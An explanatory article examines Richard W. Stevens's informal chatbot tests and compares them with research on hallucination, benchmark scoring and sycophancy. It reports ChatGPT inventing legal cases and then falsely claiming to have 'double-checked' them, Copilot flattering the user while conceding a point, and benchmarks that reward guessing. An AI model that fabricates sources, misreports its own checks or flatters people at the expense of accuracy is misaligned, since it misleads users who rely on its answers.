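# Richard W. Stevens's Tests of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots

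## Who is Richard W. Stevens, and what did he ask ChatGPT in 2023?

Richard W. Stevens is an American lawyer and writer who has put questions to AI chatbots, programs that converse with users in ordinary language, and published accounts of the results. OpenAI released the best known chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Stevens warns readers, particularly lawyers, against trusting chatbots' answers, and he argues that the programs know nothing about what they print. His tests are small and informal, and he types the questions and judges the replies himself.

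According to the author's note in Mind Matters' *Hawaiʻi’s Indefinite COVID Lockdown* (2022), Stevens has a computer science degree from the University of California, San Diego, and a law degree, with high honors, from the University of San Diego. His articles draw on both fields. He litigated civil and administrative cases in California and Washington, D.C., taught legal research and writing at the George Washington and George Mason law schools, and specialized in appellate briefs and in motions that can end a case before trial. In a podcast interview, Mind Matters' *Can Lawyer Robots Solve Complex Legal Cases* (2023), he said he had also edited a book of jury instructions for the D.C. bar for 25 years, which bears on his later tests.

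These pieces appeared on Mind Matters, a website and podcast about human and artificial intelligence. Its publisher is the Walter Bradley Center, where Stevens is a fellow. The center is part of Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of a designer. Mind Matters promises coverage "from a perspective that values the unique capabilities of human beings" on its *About* page. The center asks for donations beneath Stevens's articles "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism," the belief that humans differ in kind from animals and machines. The publisher therefore has a stake in one answer to whether machines can think. This matters more for what Stevens infers from the errors he reports than for the errors themselves, since anyone can look up a date or a court case he cites.

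### How a chatbot produces text

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an automatic procedure compares the prediction with the actual text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. This process repeats an enormous number of times. Developers then train the model further, often using human ratings of sample answers, so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. An ordinary conversation does not change the weights. When a user types a question, the model calculates how likely each possible fragment is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

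*What Do Chatbots Know?* (2023), a post on *The Chicago Manual of Style*'s blog, CMOS Shop Talk, describes chatbots' output as words "statistically likely to correspond to a specific prompt." According to the post, this predictive ability makes chatbots very good at writing plausible sentences in almost any style.

A chatbot's language model can produce plausible but false sentences because its basic procedure doesn't look anything up. It does absorb a lot of true information, since true statements about familiar subjects recur throughout its training text and so become the likely continuation. On an obscure point, though, the training text may contain few of the facts but many examples of the form they usually take. An American court citation, for example, usually gives the names of two parties, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. A model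 that has processed thousands of citations can produce a well-formed one for a case that no court ever heard. This is usually called a "hallucination", meaning a false or unsupported statement that a chatbot presents as fact, including invented sources, cases and events. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, but in early 2023 ChatGPT normally answered from its weights alone.

### Imaginary judges and robot lawyers

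Several of Stevens's early articles on AI and law contain no chatbot session. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, he asked how a computer would interpret a Hawaii statute under which an emergency declared by the governor automatically ends after 60 days. The governor had extended his COVID-19 emergency powers far past 60 days by issuing repeated proclamations, and the state's courts had let him. Stevens argued that software could only return the interpretation its programmers had built into it. He had written the briefs against the governor in that dispute, as he explained in Mind Matters' *You’ve Got a Robot Lawyer in Your Pocket (Really?)* (2023).

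That second article, from January 2023, is a critique of DoNotPay, an app whose maker advertised it as "the world's first robot lawyer." Stevens based the critique on the company's publicity. He granted that the app could help with a parking ticket by leading a user through the elements of the offense, but doubted that it could do much in a suit against a governor. *AI in the Courtroom*, published by Mind Matters in April 2023, describes his attempt to design a machine judge called "CourtGPT" in seven modules. He got stuck on the module that decides the case. Eminent judges have admitted that they reach decisions partly by hunch and cannot describe how, and Stevens concluded that nobody can program a process that has not been described.

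All of this rests on Stevens's assumption that programmers must first spell out a task in plain English, step by step. He wrote that every decent chatbot arose by similar methods. That description fits an operating system but not a language model, because the model's engineers write the training procedure, not the rules by which the model composes a sentence. Stevens partly addressed this point. He argued that a version of CourtGPT that learned from published decisions would be learning from documents that judges write to persuade, which leave out how the judges first weighed one side against the other. That is a reasonable objection to the idea that a model could recover a judge's reasoning from the law reports, but a thought experiment cannot settle the separate question of whether a model could match judges' rulings.

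### The April 2023 query

Stevens quoted ChatGPT directly that same month, in Mind Matters' *Can Professor Turley Sue ChatGPT for Libel?* Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, had reported that ChatGPT was linking him to a claim of sexual harassment. The claim was a hallucination. Nobody had ever made it, the trip on which the harassment supposedly took place never happened, Turley had never taught at the school in question, and the newspaper article that ChatGPT cited as its source did not exist. Stevens took these facts from Turley's own account and asked whether Turley could sue.

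For a public figure such as Turley, Stevens explained, a libel claim has four elements. The plaintiff must prove that:

- the defendant published a false statement about the plaintiff;
- the statement was defamatory, meaning that it tended to injure the plaintiff's professional or community standing;
- the plaintiff suffered actual injury as a result; and
- the defendant either knew that the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

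Stevens thought the first two would be easy to prove here and the third harder. The fourth was the main obstacle, particularly because the plaintiff must prove it by "clear and convincing evidence," which is higher than the usual standard of more likely than not.

Stevens then turned to the chatbot itself to consider whether ChatGPT could "know" anything. He does not print the question he typed, the date or the version of the program. He writes only "Ask ChatGPT," so the question was presumably some form of "What are you?" The reply, which he shortened, described the program as "a large language model trained by OpenAI" and "designed to understand natural language and generate responses." Its purpose was to help users produce "human-like text based on their input."

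The reply described ChatGPT as generating text, with no claim that it tells the truth or knows anything. Stevens reasoned that a program that knows nothing cannot publish a statement knowing it to be false. It cannot be reckless either, he argued, because it is not a "caring" machine and has no awareness of the harm a sentence might do. He thought the people who built it would also be hard to hold liable, because they cannot foresee any particular sentence ChatGPT will produce. He concluded that everyday defamation law offers the victims little recourse.

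The quotation is weak evidence for this argument. It includes the words "designed to understand natural language," which Stevens ignores. If ChatGPT's description of itself is evidence that the program knows nothing, it is equally evidence that the program understands English. It is safer to draw neither conclusion. A chatbot describes itself through the same word-by-word process that produced the story about Turley, and OpenAI's training probably shaped how ChatGPT introduces itself. The description is useful for learning how OpenAI wants customers to see the product, but it is a poor guide to how the program works.

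Stevens noted that the defendant in a successful civil suit has always been a person or an organization. ChatGPT is neither, so the state of mind that matters legally is that of OpenAI and its staff. He was later more open to a lawsuit on this basis. In a conversation with Robert J. Marks, the engineering professor who directs the Bradley Center, he suggested that a plaintiff might argue that the programmers created software that would produce defamatory lies and did not care. "That might be your hook," he told Marks in Mind Matters' *Exploring the Mind-Brain Relationship and Challenging Materialism*. He also discussed treating a chatbot as a defective product, in which case the victim would not have to prove anyone's state of mind.

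As a test of accuracy, the April query turned up nothing. Stevens did not allege any mistake in the reply.

### A case that ChatGPT would not decide

Stevens described a second session on the Mind Matters podcast in June 2023. He had been telling Marks about a parking ticket from his student days. Before putting the ticket on his car, the officer had agreed to take it back, but it went into the system anyway, and months later he learned of a warrant for his arrest. California law required an officer to attach a ticket to the vehicle. In court the officer could not remember the car, Stevens testified that she had never attached the ticket, and the judge found reasonable doubt. Stevens argued that even a $10 case can depend on whom the judge believes, which no checklist can settle.

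Stevens told Marks that he had tested what would persuade ChatGPT. He made up a case and kept presenting it to the chatbot, adding more facts each time. ChatGPT first replied that it could not really decide, and later that there was not enough evidence for a decision. Stevens took the exchange as a sign that persuasion is "very human stuff" and that none of it is computable.

Stevens did not give the prompts, the date or the ChatGPT version, say what the case was about, or accuse ChatGPT of any error. The two replies are consistent, since a lack of evidence is a good reason not to decide. A cautious human judge might have answered the same way given so few facts. OpenAI may also have trained the model to be cautious about legal questions, or the model may have been unable to follow the case. Without a transcript, we can't tell which explanation is right, so the session adds little to the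 argument about computability.

### Fake citations and other people's tests

The most serious chatbot error Stevens wrote about in 2023 is one he reported second-hand. His Mind Matters article *Lawyer Hammered for Using ChatGPT* describes *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit by an airline passenger who said a metal serving cart had injured his knee. Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the case because it was filed too late. The passenger's lawyer, Steven A. Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research his filing opposing dismissal, and Avianca's lawyers then reported that they could not find at least six of the precedents it cited. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, cited with a volume and page number that lead to the middle of an unrelated abortion decision from a different court.

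Schwartz went back to ChatGPT and asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it said yes. When he asked for the source, the chatbot apologized for the earlier confusion and said that, "upon double-checking," it had found that the case did exist and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. The case did not exist, so the chatbot had made up the check too. Schwartz told the court that he "did not comprehend" that ChatGPT could mislead him. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, thought his confusion was typical. She said in the university's *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself* that the vast majority of people using such models do not really understand how they work or what their limits are.

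Stevens added a professional's reading of the brief, noting that nearly all of its citations lacked "pinpoint" page numbers, which direct a judge to the exact passage. He pointed out that a lawyer who had tried to supply them would have discovered at once that the cases were missing. He also wrote that ChatGPT "lied" to Schwartz. This seems inconsistent with his April article, because lying requires knowing the truth, and he had argued that ChatGPT never does. He quotes a more exact description from OpenAI, which warns that the program "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers."

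He did run one test for this article, though on GPTZero rather than a chatbot. GPTZero is a program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Stevens pasted in the exchange between Schwartz and ChatGPT, and GPTZero rated it "likely to be written entirely by a human." That was wrong, since ChatGPT had written every answer and most of the words. But the test used a single short sample that mixed two authors, which is hard to classify, so it doesn't show how often GPTZero fails.

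Two of Stevens's colleagues also tested chatbots on facts, and a reader of Mind Matters could easily credit him with their results. In 2023, John West of Discovery Institute asked Bard, the Google chatbot now called Gemini, about the legality of teaching evidence for intelligent design in public schools. Mind Matters' *Chatbot offers info on a legal case* reprints his account. Bard told him that the US Supreme Court had ruled such teaching unconstitutional in *Kitzmiller v. Dover*. In fact, a federal district court decided that case, which never reached the Supreme Court, and the ruling binds only part of Pennsylvania. When West asked for sources, Bard repeatedly invented court rulings, including their names and courts.

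Marks asked both chatbots who he was. ChatGPT credited him with a department chairmanship he had never held and a book he had never written, while Bard replied that it had never heard of him. ChatGPT invites users to say whether an answer looks right. Stevens, who by then subscribed to ChatGPT, objected in his Mind Matters conversation with Marks that a user who has to ask who Marks is cannot know whether he wrote the book, and that an enemy of Marks might confirm the falsehood on purpose.

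The questions to Bard therefore came from West and Marks. Stevens has described his own sessions with ChatGPT in 2023 and with Microsoft's Copilot, which he cross-examined about the history of juries for Mind Matters (2025).

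## What happened when Stevens cross-examined Copilot about jury nullification?

Stevens began questioning Copilot while editing another author's book about systems of government, because he wanted to confirm a claim about how judges and juries should work. Copilot is the chatbot that Microsoft offers through its Bing search engine. Stevens described the exchange in *Students Beware*, which Mind Matters published in August 2025.

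Jury nullification occurs when a jury acquits a defendant it believes broke the law, because it thinks the law or its application is unjust. Juries can do this because no court can reverse a verdict of not guilty. American lawyers have long disputed whether juries also have a right to do it.

### The questions and the answers

Stevens asked where the doctrine of jury nullification came from in the United States. He thought Copilot's 283-word answer was generally good, but he followed up on its statement that the Founders had put jury trial into the Constitution, for example in the Sixth Amendment, because they saw juries as a safeguard against tyrannical laws. The Sixth Amendment guarantees criminal defendants an impartial jury but does not mention nullification, so Stevens asked why it supported the doctrine.

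Copilot replied that the connection rested on "historical interpretation and structural inference." It added that juries in the Founding Era "often acquitted defendants under laws they deemed unjust," and gave the Fugitive Slave Act as an example. Stevens knew that Congress had passed a Fugitive Slave Act in 1850, more than half a century after the Founding Era. He says Copilot's first answer contained the same mistake, but he does not quote that sentence.

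Stevens asked Copilot why it had brought up the Act when discussing the Founding Era. Copilot began its reply with "Excellent catch, Richard" and agreed that the Act of 1850 did not belong to that period. He then asked why the first answer had put the two together. Copilot complimented him again and said the error came from mixing up two periods while looking for an example of resistance to unjust laws. It then explained what it should have written.

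Stevens found it interesting that Copilot could explain its error, but only after he had spotted it. This is less strange given that language models generate likely continuations of a conversation. His pointed question implied that the Act did not fit the Founding Era, so an apology with the date 1850 was a likely continuation. A pointed question can also lead a model to apologize for a correct answer. Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

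The whole conversation ran to more than 5,200 words, most of them Copilot's. Stevens published extracts, some condensed, and does not say whether Copilot searched the web or linked to sources.

Part of the conversation concerned why users miss such mistakes. Copilot gave three causes: a fluent reply feels correct, a confident tone suggests reliability, and technical detail can hide an inaccuracy. It advised users who do not know a subject to probe the structure of an answer instead of its facts. They could:

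- ask where a claim comes from;
- pin down the period or jurisdiction;
- ask why a case supports the conclusion; and
- ask whether a practice was typical at the time.

This is sensible advice, but it did not fully work for Stevens. He had pressed Copilot on the period, and he later discovered that its answer left out something important.

### How a correction reaches other users

Stevens then asked whether Copilot, having admitted an error to one user, would give the corrected answer to others who asked the same question. It replied, "I don't automatically propagate user-supplied corrections to other users." It could remember things within a conversation and draw on its history with him, but one person's input did not update its general knowledge. Stevens asked why it found this acceptable. Copilot gave three reasons:

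- A user's correction might be wrong or come from the fringe, and a stable model keeps answers uniform.
- Its knowledge changes only through retraining, with expert review and tests to catch unintended side effects.
- If it treated every user's edits as true, people could flood it with misinformation.

Copilot called this a trade-off and acknowledged that mistakes can last longer as a result. Stevens took the answer as an admission that accuracy comes second.

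Copilot's basic answer matches how chatbots generally work. Each time a user sends a message, the product gives the model the text of the conversation so far. Stevens's correction became part of that text, so it could influence every later reply in the same conversation. The correction did not change the model's weights, so it would not carry over to a new conversation.

Some chatbots, including Copilot, also store notes about a user and add them to that user's later conversations. The phrase "our shared history" in Copilot's reply probably refers to this feature. Such a note might help Stevens the next time he asks about juries, but it wouldn't affect anyone else's answers.

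A correction can reach other people through web search. A chatbot that searches the web adds passages from the pages it finds to the model's input. If a search about jury nullification turned up Stevens's article, Copilot could give another user the date 1850 without any change to its weights.

The developer can also retrain the model. Companies can use conversations and users' ratings as training material, so a correction might have some effect, but it would be one example among an enormous number. The weights contain no single entry for the date of a statute, so an adjustment that fixes one answer can spoil others. Developers therefore test a new version before they release it.

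Copilot accepted Stevens's correction at once, but it could not change its own weights or other users' conversations. The article's headline, which uses the words "Won't Correct," misleadingly suggests that it refused. Microsoft chose this design, so Microsoft should be the one to explain why it is acceptable. Copilot's account of Microsoft's procedures is less reliable than its basic answer, because a model cannot observe whether experts review an update, and Stevens cites no company document saying that they do.

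There are good reasons for the design, and Stevens had already given one in 2023, when he worried that an enemy of Robert Marks might deliberately confirm ChatGPT's errors. A chatbot that passed every correction on to everyone would give that enemy far more power. Microsoft had a similar problem in 2016, when users got its Twitter chatbot Tay to post racist messages within a day of its release.

Stevens is still right that the next person to ask about nullification may get the same mistake, however many users have already pointed it out. He did not test how likely this is. He could have repeated his question in a new conversation, ideally several times, since a chatbot's answers vary. Copilot told him how to report the error to the people who maintain the software, but he thought the procedure "rather involved" and did not try it.

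### The law that neither of them mentioned

While finishing the article, Stevens looked for links to sources on the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 and learned that there had also been one in 1793. He wrote that he had been wrong and that Copilot had not corrected him. The 1850 Act's full title would have alerted him, since it describes the law as an amendment to the Act of February 12, 1793.

In the sentence that Stevens prints from the second answer, Copilot names "the Fugitive Slave Act" without a year. President Washington signed the first law of that name less than six years after the Constitutional Convention, in or very near the founding period. In the published extracts, the year 1850 first appears in Copilot's reply to Stevens's challenge. Copilot agreed with his dating, but a good historian would have told him about the earlier law.

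The episode also supports Copilot's argument that users' corrections may be wrong. Stevens's correction was incomplete, and a system that adopted it would have told other users that there was only one Fugitive Slave Act.

None of this supports Copilot's original claim, which was about verdicts. Copilot had said that juries of the Founding Era often acquitted people charged under the Act.

### Did juries of the founding period acquit under the 1793 Act?

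Copilot had good support for what it said about the Founders' regard for juries. Shymansky (2019), in *The Great Bulwark of . . . Political Liberties*, a study of juries and slavery law, quotes Alexander Hamilton's description of criminal juries as a barrier to tyranny by elected officials. Early American juries commonly decided questions of law as well as fact. Stevens was right that the Sixth Amendment does not mention nullification, but Copilot's "historical interpretation" is a reasonable reading of what the Founders expected of a jury.

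The claim about acquittals is much weaker. Under the section reprinted in Dickinson College's *1793 Fugitive Slave Act*, anyone who hid a fugitive or hindered a slaveholder from recovering one owed a $500 penalty, which the slaveholder could sue for as a debt. The Act therefore made helping someone escape from slavery grounds for a civil suit, with no criminal charge on which a jury could acquit. A civil jury could still side with a defendant against the evidence, but its verdict was less final than an acquittal because the judge could order a new trial.

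Juries did hear suits under the Act. Shymansky describes an 1822 Pennsylvania case in which a Supreme Court justice, Bushrod Washington, rebuked a lower court judge for taking the question of a fugitive's identity away from the jury. But that was almost 30 years after the Act passed. Shymansky describes "a sort of truce" in the first decades, when northern states did not obstruct the law and federal judges respected local practice. He reports no wave of verdicts against the Act in those years.

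Other writers place the acquittals later. In Famous Trials' *What is jury nullification?*, the law professor Douglas Linder dates nullification in fugitive slave cases to the mid-1800s. Even Cato Institute's *Jury Nullification*, a book that argues for the practice, says juries rarely used the power before 1835. Copilot's "often" is therefore doubtful for the founding period as a whole, and no good evidence supports it for cases under the 1793 Act.

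A court opinion suggests how the error may have arisen. In *United States v. Dougherty*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a judge need not tell jurors that they can disregard the law (Leventhal, 1972). Reviewing the history for the court, Leventhal singled out the acquittals that people most often praise: the 18th-century acquittal of Peter Zenger, a New York printer charged with seditious libel, and the 19th-century acquittals under the fugitive slave law. Writers on nullification often mention the two together, so a model trained on such passages could easily confuse the periods.

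### The trials after 1850

Stevens also argued that Copilot was wrong to cite either Act in connection with nullification, because neither gave an alleged fugitive a right to a jury trial.

He was right about the Acts. EBSCO's *First Fugitive Slave Law* confirms that the 1793 law provided no jury for the alleged fugitive, and according to Milestone Documents' *Fugitive Slave Act of 1793*, judges consistently refused to grant one. Some northern states tried to provide juries themselves. By 1840, New York required a jury trial in every fugitive slave proceeding, but in 1842 the Supreme Court struck down a Pennsylvania law that obstructed the recovery of fugitives. Under the 1850 Act, a federal commissioner decided each case without a jury and received $10 for ruling the person a slave but only $5 for ruling the person free.

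However, Stevens's conclusion does not follow, because the people who helped fugitives did get jury trials. The 1850 Act made helping a crime, punishable by up to six months in prison and a $1,000 fine. Writers on nullification are referring to the juries in these trials, which sat in northern towns where many people hated the law.

The best-known cases arose in Boston. Shadrach Minkins had escaped from slavery in Norfolk, Virginia, in May 1850, and slave catchers arrested him in Boston the following February. A crowd rushed into the courtroom and carried him off, and he reached Canada. The federal government prosecuted several people for the rescue, including Robert Morris, a Black lawyer whose trial ended in November 1851.

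The federal Circuit Court's report of *United States v. Morris* (D. Massachusetts) shows that the defense openly asked for nullification. One of Morris's lawyers began to tell the jurors that they were judges of the law as well as the facts. If any of them conscientiously believed the 1850 Act was unconstitutional, he said, their oaths bound them to disregard a contrary instruction from the judge. Justice Benjamin Curtis stopped him and ruled that jurors must take the law from the court, partly because every jury would otherwise have the final say on whether acts of Congress were valid, though jurors did not swear to support the Constitution.

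The jury acquitted Morris anyway. This looks like nullification, but jurors give no reasons, and there are other explanations. Courthouse News, drawing on a newspaper account of the trial, reports that the defense argued that the prosecution had not proved Minkins was a slave under Virginia law, and did not dispute that Morris had helped in the escape. Curtis allowed evidence that people had bought, sold and held Minkins as a slave, but the jurors may have found it insufficient. They may also have been repelled by a prosecution witness, a police officer from Norfolk who boasted under cross-examination of how many Black people he had flogged, according to History News Network's *The United States of America v. Robert Morris*.

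Accounts of the other Boston trials conflict, though none reports a conviction. History News Network lists one dismissal and two hung juries before Morris's acquittal, while Shymansky writes that a single jury acquitted three of the rescuers. The National Park Service's *Elizur Wright* reports that a jury acquitted Wright, an abolitionist editor. In Lewis Hayden's trial, according to The Liberator Files' *June 20, 1851*, nine jurors voted to convict and three to acquit. The hung jury prevented a conviction but did not acquit Hayden, so the government could have tried him again.

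The motives of one juror, Francis Bigelow of Concord, are easier to guess because he had sheltered Minkins on his way to Canada, and so had broken the same law as the defendant he was judging. The Park Service says Bigelow served on Wright's jury, but the Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth appears to place him on Hayden's.

Elsewhere, northern juries did convict. After a crowd in Syracuse, New York, freed Jerry Henry in October 1851, prosecutors won one conviction, according to the National Park Service and Dickinson College. In Ohio, a federal grand jury indicted 37 people over the 1858 rescue of John Price (Library of Congress, 2023). The Oberlin Heritage Center's *The Oberlin Wellington Rescue 1858* names two rescuers the court convicted, Simeon Bushnell and Charles Langston.

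Stevens was therefore wrong to reject the connection Copilot made between the fugitive slave laws and jury nullification. A better answer to his opening question would have used Zenger's trial as its example from before independence and moved the fugitive slave cases to the 1850s.

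## How do his findings compare with systematic research on chatbot errors?

A single conversation can show that a chatbot makes a certain kind of error, but not how often. Stevens's opening question to Copilot produced one error in one try, which is statistically compatible with any error rate from about 2.5% to 100%. To measure a rate, researchers choose many questions in advance and score every answer by the same rule.

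### What a small test can show

How much readers can learn from a small test depends on how the tester runs it and what he publishes. In April 2023 Donald Knuth (2023), a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote 20 questions for ChatGPT before seeing any answers. A graduate student typed them in, and Knuth published every question and reply unedited, with his own comments. Readers can therefore see both the successes and the failures and check his marking.

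Knuth was impressed by much of ChatGPT's output, especially the prose. The reply that read best, on the number of chapters in Leon Uris's novel *The Haj*, was "almost totally wrong." ChatGPT described 51 chapters and an epilogue in three parts, while the book has a prelude, 77 chapters and no epilogue. Knuth's correction also contains an error, since it gives the book four parts and then lists five. Knuth wanted to see the form of the answers, and several questions were deliberate traps, so we can learn little about ordinary use from the share of wrong answers.

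In *Errors From ChatGPT* (2023), Herb Lin, a Stanford specialist in cyber policy, asked ChatGPT about himself, printed the transcript, and checked each claim. ChatGPT described his views on passwords and on diversity fairly well, but it supported them with congressional testimony he never gave and articles he never wrote. One citation included the number of a real Senate hearing, but that hearing was about cosmetics. Lin could judge these claims very well, but he tested ChatGPT on only one subject.

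Stevens's Copilot article is weaker evidence than either. He published only extracts, so readers cannot tell how many of Copilot's other statements were right, and he did not check all of them in print.

A tester can also keep asking questions until the chatbot makes an error. Joe Patrice raised this objection in Above the Law's 2023 article *Jonathan Turley Finds A Way To Make ChatGPT All About Him*. He directed it at Eugene Volokh, the law professor whose query produced the false accusation against Turley. Volokh had asked for at least five examples of sexual harassment by law professors, with newspaper quotations. Patrice asked how many searches Volokh had run before he got the wrong answer he was apparently hoping for. In general, if a chatbot gets 5% of answers wrong, someone who asks 20 unrelated questions has a 64% chance of finding at least one error.

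This objection mostly does not apply to Stevens. He began the Copilot session with a real editing query, and by his account the first answer already contained the error. He then asked about that error instead of looking for new ones. But he also chose which session to write about, and he would not have written an article about a correct answer on juries. He does not say how many other questions Copilot had answered for him without trouble.

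### Why language models guess

Stevens treats factual errors as a sign that chatbots have no mind. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a more specific explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that hallucinations begin as ordinary statistical errors and persist because developers reward guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

The first part of the argument concerns training on large amounts of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model that writes its own statements will make errors at a rate at least about twice its error rate when sorting statements into true and false. Some facts, such as birthdays, are very hard to sort because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that a model with only this training will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.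 The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Developers could then train the model to say "I don't know." The second part of the argument is that they have not done this very well because they compare models on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a stated scoring rule), most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. On a test of 100 questions, for example, a model might know the answers to 60 and have a one in four chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly.

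| | Admits ignorance on 40 questions | Guesses on 40 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 30 |
| Score with no penalty | 60 | 70 |
| Score with 3 points off for each wrong answer | 60 | −20 |

The guesser scores higher under the usual rule, despite its 30 false statements. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in each test and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. The penalty of 3 in the table corresponds to a threshold of 75%. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used plain right-or-wrong scoring and gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

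Web search helps, but it does not remove the incentive. When a search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores better than an admission.

This account fits the errors of 2023 well. A book that Robert Marks never wrote and an appeal that no court heard are the kind of errors a model would produce if it guessed at obscure facts. The account fits the Copilot error less well, because the date of the 1850 Fugitive Slave Act appears in very many texts. Kalai and colleagues also list errors in the training text as a cause of false answers, and a muddled passage about nullification could have misled Copilot.

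There are other explanations for chatbot errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a 2024 proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. It also cites evidence that larger models contain usable signals of their own uncertainty, so chatbots could still do much better. Kalai and colleagues are persuasive about benchmarks, but the companies that build chatbots decide how to train them and could penalize guesses, whatever public leaderboards reward.

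### How often do chatbots get facts wrong?

The most useful comparison for the Copilot session is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, shortly before Stevens published his article, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions. The broadcasters' journalists rated 2,709 answers.

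They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers overall and in 37% of Copilot's. The most common problem was poor sourcing, such as a link to a page that did not support the claim. Serious accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, ranging from 18% to 22% across the four assistants. Copilot was therefore no worse than its competitors, and Stevens would probably have found similar mistakes in any of them.

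Some of Copilot's errors closely resemble the one Stevens caught, in which it wrongly placed the fugitive slave trials in the Founding Era. It told a Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death. It told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a 2006 article. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, used the term "chronological confusion" for this kind of error, in which the assistants combined material from different times into one misleading account. The assistants also refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions individual broadcasters had added.

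These figures do not give an error rate for legal history. Many of the questions concerned fast-moving or disputed news, and the results varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. Still, they reported that the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own results fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later.

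Chatbots now run on much newer models. *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 difficult factual questions in six fields, including law. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer, so it discourages guessing, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, and the best score was 4.8. In October 2026 the company reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* that Claude Opus 5.5 led a revised version with a score of 48. The following month it ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second for the share of questions answered correctly.

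The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate," which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, answered 67% of questions correctly and had an overall score of 43, so it must have answered about 24% wrongly and given partial answers or none to about 9%. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 73% (24 out of 33). MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model can achieve this by declining to answer almost every question, which would make it safe but not very helpful.

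The rates vary widely between models. A personal blog post from June 2026, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way*, quoted rates of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 28% for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that by November a Google model had reached 4.2%, the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. At that rate, the model gave no more than about two wrong answers per 100 questions. So a model can answer many questions correctly and still decline to answer most of those it can't.

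Developers still have reason to encourage guessing, because Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models gives twice as much weight to the share of right answers on this benchmark as to the avoidance of hallucination.

A chatbot's answers to the same question can also change from day to day, which Stevens's single query could not reveal. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), covers 22 of those questions. Many answers were reliable, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, the answers were clearly inconsistent over time.

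Google DeepMind's test, Humanity's First Exam, measures how often a model gets easy questions right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reported in December that the best model scored 92.4%. The standard is demanding, since a model that answers a question correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting it right 100 times in a row. But millions of people ask chatbots easy questions, so some of them will get wrong answers even if errors are rare.

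### Legal research and invented citations

The airline case that Stevens covered in 2023 involved a general-purpose chatbot without a legal database. Legal publishers soon offered tools that search real cases before they answer. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested three of these tools, from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, on more than 200 legal questions. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 on its own. The researchers counted both false statements of law and statements that the cited source did not support as hallucinations.

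Those rates are out of date because the publishers have since changed their products and the underlying models, but the kind of error still matters. Looking for page numbers would have exposed the airline brief, but when a tool cites a real case for something the court never held, the lawyer has to read the case to find the error.

Invented citations also persist. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 court cases with AI-fabricated citations, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. The count shows that people kept filing fabricated citations despite publicity about the 2023 case. It is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, and judges and opponents now look harder for fakes.

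Stevens's warning to lawyers has held up very well. Ehrlich's *AI in the courts* (2025) describes a federal appeals court that referred a lawyer to its grievance panel over a nonexistent case in a reply brief, and a Pennsylvania federal court that imposed a $2,500 sanction. A later order against attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations exceeded $110,000.

### Giving way when challenged

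Copilot conceded its error as soon as Stevens questioned it. To tell whether a chatbot concedes because it was wrong or only because it was challenged, a researcher has to dispute right answers as well as wrong ones. Aaron Fanous and colleagues did this in *SycEval* (2025), using mathematical and medical questions to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their rebuttals grew stronger, from a simple statement that the answer was wrong to an argument with an invented citation.

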